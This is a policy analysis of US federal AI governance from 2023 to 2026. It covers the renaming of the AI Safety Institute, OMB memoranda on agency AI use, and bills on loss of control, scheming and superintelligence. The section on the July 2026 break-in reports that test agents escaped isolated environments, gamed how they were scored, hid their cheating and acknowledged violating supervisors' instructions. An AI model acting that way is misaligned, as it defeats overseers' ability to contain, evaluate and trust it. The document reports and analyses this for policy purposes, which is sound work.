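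Harris's question shows that both harms matter, but not that one policy should handle both. Judging whether a model can help make a pathogen takes biologists with access to secret information, while judging whether a benefits program treats people fairly depends on law and on talking to the people it serves. Agencies divided the work along these lines, so the disagreement was partly about the word "safety" and about which work should get attention and money.

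Combining the senses also meant that people who disliked equity rules could reject the whole order, including tests for biological weapons that many of them might have supported alone. A contributor to Brookings warned that without legislation the order would remain exposed to partisanship. Congress passed none of the bills that would have put the order's main requirements into law. Trump won the election on November 5, 2024, less than four weeks before the agencies' deadline under M-24-10.

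## How "safety" was removed from federal names and guidance in 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. This ended the reporting duty on companies that train the largest models, but, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, it did not undo the actions agencies had already taken under the order. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept its name for the time being, and M-24-10, OMB's rules for agencies' own use of AI, stayed in force.

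Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (White House, 2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI. The words "safe" and "trustworthy" each appear once in the new order, in the title of the revoked order.

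The order's opening section calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defines neither phrase. Officials had to judge earlier actions against the order's policy on dominance, which does not mention bias, so the order did not strictly require any agency to drop a fairness test. But it showed agencies what the President thought was wrong with the old approach.

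### The Paris speech and the research agreements

According to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on February 11 that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, the title of an earlier summit. He added that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: American technology as the world's standard, light regulation, AI without ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers.

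Vance used "safety" to mean excessive caution more than a property of a system. An official could agree with him about caution and still test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The speech changed no one's duties, but the institute was already in trouble. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that AISI's staff had not been invited to Paris, and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. The firings are weak evidence of hostility to safety work in particular, because they hit new staff across the government, and AISI, itself new, had mostly new staff.

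Britain dropped "safety" at about the same time. Days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

Wired magazine reported that in March NIST sent members of AISI's consortium a revised research agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. The new text asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", the phrase from the January order. Such agreements give outside partners no federal money, so the new wording could redirect the members' joint work but could not cut off a grant.

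### From AISI to CAISI

In the days before the institute's name changed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the new name would keep the word "safety", citing two people familiar with the plan. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the report was right, officials dropped "safety" at the last moment, after they had settled much of the body's work, which suggests that they objected to the word itself.

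In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet AISI had no power to regulate, and its testing agreements were voluntary. Carvao (2025) read the renaming of AISI as CAISI as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because it said that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but also that CAISI would keep their systems secure by national security standards.

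The table compares the tasks in Lutnick's statement with those given for AISI by the Commerce Department and by the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
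| Discrimination and privacy | Reducing algorithmic discrimination, and AI that preserves privacy | None listed |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None listed |
| Adversaries' AI | None listed | Its abilities and adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Work with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |

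Lutnick's statement does not define "demonstrable". Its examples are dangers a tester can check directly, for instance by giving a model a piece of software and seeing whether it finds a way in. Other worries are harder to demonstrate, such as a model that might deceive its operators in circumstances nobody has yet produced. Self-replication was on the interim list of tests that companies had to report under Executive Order 14110. It is not among CAISI's examples, but these are introduced with "such as", so it could still be covered. The statement does mention deception, as "covert, malicious behavior" that a hostile developer might plant in an adversary's system, whereas alignment researchers worry that a model could learn to deceive in training without anyone intending it.

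NIST's consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost another year. In its 2023 call for members, NIST had said the group would help improve the safety and trustworthiness of AI. On May 29, 2026, the consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. NIST gave the work to six task groups and restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security.

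Another of the six, which NIST runs with the intelligence agencies' research arm, works on bias effects and other limits of generative AI. Its subjects include "misinformation", a word the White House had told NIST ten months earlier to remove from its risk framework. The group aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts, so "misinformation" here apparently covers false statements a model makes to its user, not rumors people spread online.

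### Interpretability, control and robustness

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the January order had called for. None of its headings contains "safety". One promises investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to the plan, this investment is needed because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behavior is hard to predict and it is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

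AI safety researchers had worked on these problems for years, and many of them could have described them the same way. The plan gives a different reason for solving them, which is that unpredictable behavior keeps the government from using AI fully. Research that explains a model's decisions serves that goal and a safety researcher's equally well, but research on when to stop developing a system would be harder to justify on these grounds.

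The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on the three subjects. Only "robustness" gets a clear technical meaning, because the program would study "adversarial robustness", the narrower of the word's two senses. "Control" is the vaguest of the three words. The plan mentions "AI control systems" and, in a proposed contest for university researchers, tests of "use control". The first phrase could cover research on getting safe work out of models that may resist their operators, or ordinary engineering of limits and off switches. The second sounds more like restricting who may use a model and for what.

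The plan also uses "alignment", but in a sense that few alignment researchers would recognize. CAISI is to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A model that matched those talking points because its developers intended it to would also be aligned in the researchers' sense.

The plan kept testing for severe dangers. It assigned CAISI to lead evaluations of whether the most advanced American models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, a longer list than the examples Lutnick gave in June.

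### "High-impact AI"

The rules for agencies' own AI had changed by then. On April 3, ten days after its deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). When the White House (2025) announced the memo, it quoted an official who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

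M-24-10 had two classes, safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, with extra duties for the second. M-25-21 has one. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, jobs and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
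- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

The merger narrowed what counted as harm. The old definition of safety named mental health, harassment, the climate and the environment, all of which the new one omits. OMB also dropped voting systems, industrial emissions and software that detects student cheating from the uses it presumes to be covered. An agency could still cover some of these, for example by treating mental health as part of health, since OMB says its list is not exhaustive.

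The merger widened protection in one respect. M-24-10 required a way to contest a decision only for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 requires it, "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI. A visitor wrongly turned away by software that controls entry to a government building should therefore now have an appeal. That software was on the old safety list, and AI in that class did not have to offer one.

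OMB also kept the old vocabulary. Agencies must still "deploy trustworthy AI" and give priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", and they must follow the principles of Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI. These terms remain as general aims, while the "high-impact" category now determines which systems carry duties.

### "Ideological bias" in federal purchasing

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the same day as the Action Plan. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that developers have built in accordance with two principles:

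- **Truth-seeking:** a model must be truthful, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

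The order also changed what "bias" meant. In M-24-10, the word mostly referred to systems that worked worse, or made harmful decisions more often, for some groups of people. In the order, it refers to a slant in what a model tells its users. The order's first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, which a simple accuracy test would catch. Other cases are harder. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts whose incorporation makes a model ideological, but if a user asks what researchers have found about either, a truthful answer would have to discuss it. The order does not explain how a developer should distinguish discussing a concept from incorporating it.

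The order also kept the word "trustworthy." It declares that promoting trustworthy AI is US policy and presents the two principles as the way to advance it, which gave the word another list of criteria for chatbots the government buys.

OMB's December 2025 memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so it reads as more even-handed than the order. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users, and a channel for complaints about biased outputs. They can also ask for the results of political bias tests, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics. Another optional question is which outputs the model's "content moderation and safety filters" block, a request that treats safety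 features as a possible source of bias.

Vendors that break the contract terms and refuse to fix the problem can lose the contract, and the order makes them pay to remove the model. But neither the order nor the OMB memorandum sets a passing score, and a vendor can largely satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model. Lawfare objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The first objection is fair, but the second goes too far because OMB told agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum excludes national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

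### A fraud detector and a chatbot under both sets of rules

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits uses two AI systems. One scores claims for signs of fraud, and staff suspend payment when the score is high. The other is a frontier chatbot, a general-purpose model from a leading company, which clerks use to draft routine letters.

OMB included fraud detection in its 2024 list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting and in its 2025 list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Under both, agencies must follow the same basic practices, such as testing and an impact assessment, and give people a way to contest a decision, but they must test for different things.

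Say the agency has 100,000 honest claimants, 80,000 from a majority group and 20,000 from a minority. The detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, which is 800 people in each. Its overall rate of false alarms is

1,600 ÷ 100,000 = 1.6 percent,

which may look acceptable. Under M-24-10 the agency had to compare performance between demographic groups, so it would have found that minority claimants faced four times the risk. It then had to reduce the gap if it amounted to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or if it decreased equity. M-25-21 requires the agency to assess possible effects on civil rights and to plan against "unlawful discrimination", but does not require the comparison. A careful agency would make it anyway, and another could stop at 1.6 percent.

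M-24-10 also required the agency to notify people when its AI led to a decision against them, and gave a finding of fraud as an example. M-25-21 still requires a way to appeal but no longer requires the notice. Other laws may still entitle claimants to hear that their payments have stopped, but it is hard for them to contest the software if they don't know it was used.

Taking the detector off the list also became easier. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to make that decision and report it to OMB. Now an "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary.

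Both memoranda classify a chatbot by its use, not its capability. This chatbot drafts routine letters and makes no decisions, so it falls outside the strict rules in both. If staff began asking it whose payments to suspend, it would be rights-impacting under M-24-10 and high-impact under M-25-21. M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to demand red-team results for generative AI, covering "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". M-25-21 omits this advice and directs agencies to write their own policies on acceptable use.

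M-26-04 then added duties that apply to any language model an agency buys, "regardless of the manner" in which the agency uses it. The letter-writing chatbot must therefore come with documents and contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality. The fraud detector probably does not need them, since it is not a language model and generates no content.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the fraud detector | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
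| Comparing its errors between groups | Required | Not specifically required |
| Telling a person it harmed | Required | Not required |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Class of the letter-writing chatbot | Neither | Not high-impact |
| Checks when buying the chatbot | Red-teaming encouraged | Truthfulness and neutrality terms required, under the later M-26-04 |

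None of these memoranda requires anyone to test whether the chatbot can help a user make a weapon. That testing remained CAISI's job and depended on companies' consent.

### What continued and what stopped

Reporters who compared CAISI with AISI in June 2025 mostly saw a new label. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, sign voluntary agreements and serve as industry's contact in government. CAISI's later work supports this. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that covered their resistance to hijacking and misuse. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, a test AISI's founders had not planned. For people who mainly wanted the government to check models for cyber and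 weapons risks, the renaming changed little.

The opposing view is that whole kinds of harm dropped out. Discrimination and the labeling of AI-generated content did disappear from the institute's stated tasks, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* suggests by noting that AISI's first director had made watermarking a focus. It is harder to establish how much work stopped. AISI's own testing had concentrated on national security, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The new wording may mostly have ruled out work that had not begun.

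The replacement of M-24-10 is much better evidence for this view, because it ended a binding duty four months after the duty took effect. Brookings is right that the two memoranda have a lot in common, including the inventories, the Chief AI Officers and the impact assessments. But a claimant in the minority group lost a specific protection. OMB had always classed that protection under rights, not safety, so an advocate who fought only to keep "safety" in the institute's name would have missed the change that mattered most to this claimant.

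CAISI's name may still affect what it works on. Nearly everything on its list involves an adversary or a misuser, and accidents fit poorly under "security". For example, a chatbot could worsen a lonely user's depression without anyone attacking or misusing it. The phrase "known impacts" in AISI's founding tasks would easily have covered that case. CAISI could still study it, but its director would have to explain how it relates to security.

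## Loss of control in bills before Congress, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress had been writing AI bills since 2023. The early bills dealt with harm from AI products, such as an unfair hiring decision. By 2026 the most prominent ones dealt with models that escape the control of the people running them. The executive branch moved in a different direction in 2025, when officials took "safety" out of names and guidance. By early December 2026 only one of the texts described here had become law, a provision that set up a study committee at the Pentagon.

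### Product risk, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. They wanted an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or that use AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. They also wanted people to be able to sue over harm from AI. The framework called for "safety brakes", and the examples it gave were telling people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a human review. None of these examples was a way to stop a runaway system, which the term suggests. The senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

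That November Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with several colleagues. The bill sorted AI by the decisions people use it for. "High-impact" systems affected access to things like housing, jobs, credit and health care, and "critical-impact" systems affected fields like criminal justice and critical infrastructure. In both classes, the use also had to pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Companies would have had to file reports on high-impact systems. For critical-impact systems, they would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with federal testing standards.

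Both classes depended on how a system was used, so the bill would not have covered a model still inside a laboratory, however capable the model was. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025.

A bill that Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group introduced in December 2024 was closer to the later bills. It would have created a federal office to review the most powerful models before release. The danger it addressed was still a person misusing a model, in this case to get help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The bill expired a few weeks later.

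### Two names for one institute

Two other 2024 bills would have written the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into statute. In April, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill that kept the institute's name. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST instead. The new name dropped "safety," and a model could be reliable in NIST's sense and still help someone build a weapon. But the center's functions would have mattered more than its name, and the two bills overlapped a lot. Both bodies would have worked on testing and voluntary standards.

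Committees approved both bills, but neither chamber passed either one, so no statute prevented the Commerce Department from renaming the institute in June 2025. Neither sponsor consistently used or avoided the word "safety." In 2026 Cantwell co-sponsored Young's bill to put the renamed center, CAISI, into law, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Obernolte, whose center had no "safety" in its name, put the term "critical safety incident" into his 2026 bill.

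### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence in 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal returned on September 29, 2025, with a bill about a different kind of danger. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
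- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond the scope people intended
- pursues goals other than those people intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Of the definition's seven items, only subverting oversight or shutdown comes close to the plain meaning of "loss of control", that people can no longer direct, limit or stop a system. Read literally, the definition also covers small failures that chatbots make every day. For example, a chatbot behaves contrary to its instructions if it writes 200 words when its operator asked for 100. A judge might read the definition more narrowly, because the word "otherwise" in the last item could suggest that all seven behaviors must be harmful to humanity to count, but the drafters could easily have said so.

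The item about unintended goals describes what researchers call a failure of alignment, but the bill uses "alignment" only for matching regulations to risks. The senators took most of their definition of AI from the 2020 act, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", which is hard to reconcile with the item about unintended goals.

"Scheming behavior" is narrower. It means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight. "Artificial superintelligence" is AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all three of these traits:

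- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended settings and toward broad objectives
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
- it could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might circumvent human control

The bill therefore sets a lower threshold for "superintelligence" than researchers generally do. They tend to reserve the word for AI that exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, but under the bill an AI qualifies if it matches people in most fields and has the other two traits.

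The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, to join a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so a developer that took part could release a model even if it had schemed in every test.

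The broad definition is less dangerous for companies because officials would use it to count and study loss-of-control scenarios. But it would make the counts hard to use, since they could mix wordy chatbots with models that resist shutdown. The officials would have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

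Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### The steering committee

The only provision enacted is section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It required the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study the likely path of advanced AI, including technology that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and what adversaries are doing with it. It must also propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

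This goes further than the reporting that the 2020 initiative act required, but the duty falls only on the department and requires nothing of companies.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million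 a day.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Most of the early opposition that Roll Call reported was to this provision. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected to the override. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

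Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported, and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) changed the draft's revenue test. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The new test would cover a company that spends heavily on training before it sells much.

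The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, or a cyber weapon, that is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
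- evades the control of its developer or user

Most of this comes from California's 2025 law on frontier models. Counsel Stack's copy of that law has the same thresholds and ends with almost the same words, "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The House drafters added cyber weapons and replaced "expert-level assistance" with help that is not publicly available. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's main definitions also largely matched New York's law. The idea of a model evading human control had already appeared in federal text, in Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

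Evasion counts as a catastrophic risk in the bill only if it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or huge losses. The bill uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for things that have already gone wrong. The term covers stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control" of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

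None of the bill's 22 definitions covers "loss of control". California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the House drafters dropped that condition. A harmless loss of control would therefore be reportable, though people could disagree about whether one had occurred. If an agent copied itself to an outside server on Monday and the developer found and deleted the copy on Friday, the developer might say it never lost control because it could have deleted the copy at any time. An official could answer that the developer did not control the copy while unaware of it.

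The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the size thresholds and set criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model, but its rulemaking section gives no such power over "loss of control". In a dispute after *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what that phrase means.

A reporting duty depends on the phrase. A developer of any size whose model used more than 10^26 operations would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each violation and each day it continues, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day. According to *HR9925*, a summary by the bill tracker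 PolicyRisk, willfully violating an emergency order under the bill could mean up to 10 years in prison.

Large developers would also have to publish and follow a risk plan and pay for a yearly outside audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent assessor, who would report at least every six months on whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers in each higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

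The bill defines "acceptable" by weighing the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and sees a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $500 billion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion,

so the risk is acceptable. If the chance were 5 percent, the expected loss would be $25 billion, and the company would have to reduce it. A safety engineer would usually fix a limit on the risk itself, such as one serious accident in 10,000 years, and the model would fail that limit in both cases. Weighing also lets large benefits to customers justify danger to people who never use the model.

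LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

"Control" sometimes referred to something other than the model in that summer's texts. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June listed "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure" among the security risks from AI. In that case, operators lose control of a power grid or pipeline, while the AI may be doing exactly what an attacker wants. The Pentagon's 2012 weapons directive had used "loss of control" in a similar sense.

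### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of environments that were supposed to be isolated and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

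Before the break-in, loss of control was a prediction, and the main House draft called for companies to plan for it and report it. Afterward, members of Congress could cite it as something that had happened, and they proposed letting officials shut models down or banning some models.

The incident would easily count as a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, since the agents broke rules and operated beyond their intended scope, and hiding the cheating was probably scheming. Whether it would count under the FRONTIER Act is less clear. OpenAI could argue that it could always have switched the agents off. The Act's deception clause excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and this was a test of hacking, so the exclusion should not apply. But officials would still have to show that the deception signaled a materially higher catastrophic risk.

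A House bill for an AI "kill switch" followed. It would let the Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, shut off, slow or suppress a model, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Possible triggers include concealing capabilities, evading shutdown orders, loss-of-control scenarios, and conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Those death and damage thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and the power is much stronger than a reporting requirement. On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write voluntary guidelines for using agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

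### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, had used the language of control before the break-in. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that his March 2026 bill to halt construction of AI data centers relied on an open letter that asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The phrase supported the case for the halt, but no duty in the bill depended on its meaning.

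His next bill gave such words much more force. On September 3 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled in full on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sanders's office, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

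ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the first kind as a system that exceeds human ability. The summary's "match or exceed" is wider because it includes AI that is only as good as people. The ban is also wider than the Hawley-Blumenthal definition because it requires only one trait, not three together. The word "superintelligence" became more confusing that same month, when President Trump ordered agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

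The bill adds another term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. These traits include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

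Development of advanced AI would also pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and get approval before release. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

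The bill, S. 5493, was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to ABC News, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the kill switch, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

### The Senate's other plans and a narrower ban

Thune and Klobuchar, the pair behind the 2023 bill, were by then negotiating a new one with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision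 in court.

Under this plan "unsafe" would have legal force, since an official's judgment could keep a product off the market. The word's scope was undecided. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, which are dangers of misuse, and the reported terms did not mention loss of control. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests.

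Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published her own framework on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) would require NIST to write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks and bar the release of any covered model without an independent audit. The risks include "loss of human control" and agents escaping secure testing environments, a clear reference to the events of July. The framework uses "safe" for standards that bind companies, a large change from her 2024 bill, which would have given AISI a statutory basis for voluntary work. The framework had no legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that the penalties were not yet settled.

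In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

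Cantwell's framework, as Roll Call described it, would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Telling a model to write training code would therefore fall outside her framework but might violate a ban modeled on the September bill.

The table compares the main terms. For bills that have not passed, the last column shows what would follow if Congress enacted them.

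| Text and status | Term | Definition | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar bill, 2023; expired | Critical-impact AI | AI for certain weighty decisions that puts rights or safety at significant risk | Deploying it | Risk assessment and self-certification |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025; introduced | Loss-of-control scenario | Any of seven departures from what people instructed or intended | Training above 10^26 operations | Mandatory federal testing, with no pass mark |
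| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026; partly replaced by H.R. 9925 | Catastrophic risk | Foreseeable risk of over 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Annual revenue above $500 million | Published risk plan |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026; in committee | Loss of control | None | Reasonable belief that it has happened | Report within 72 hours |
| House kill switch bill, 2026; unveiled | Triggering event | Evading shutdown, 10 deaths and loss of control, among others | Homeland Security secretary's decision | Model shut off or slowed |
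| Senate duty-of-care draft, September 2026; no text | Unsafe model | Unpublished | Government's judgment | Release blocked |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026; introduced | Artificial superintelligence | Matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Developing or deploying it | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Same bill | Precursor characteristic | Any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has one | Ban |
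| Cantwell framework, October 2026; no text | Loss of human control | None | Coverage by NIST's standards | Independent audit before release |
| Casar's plan, November 2026; no text | Recursive self-improvement | None | Undecided | Ban |

### Whether the ban would cover existing AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw systems people already use. The magazine based this argument on the bill's precursor list, which begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

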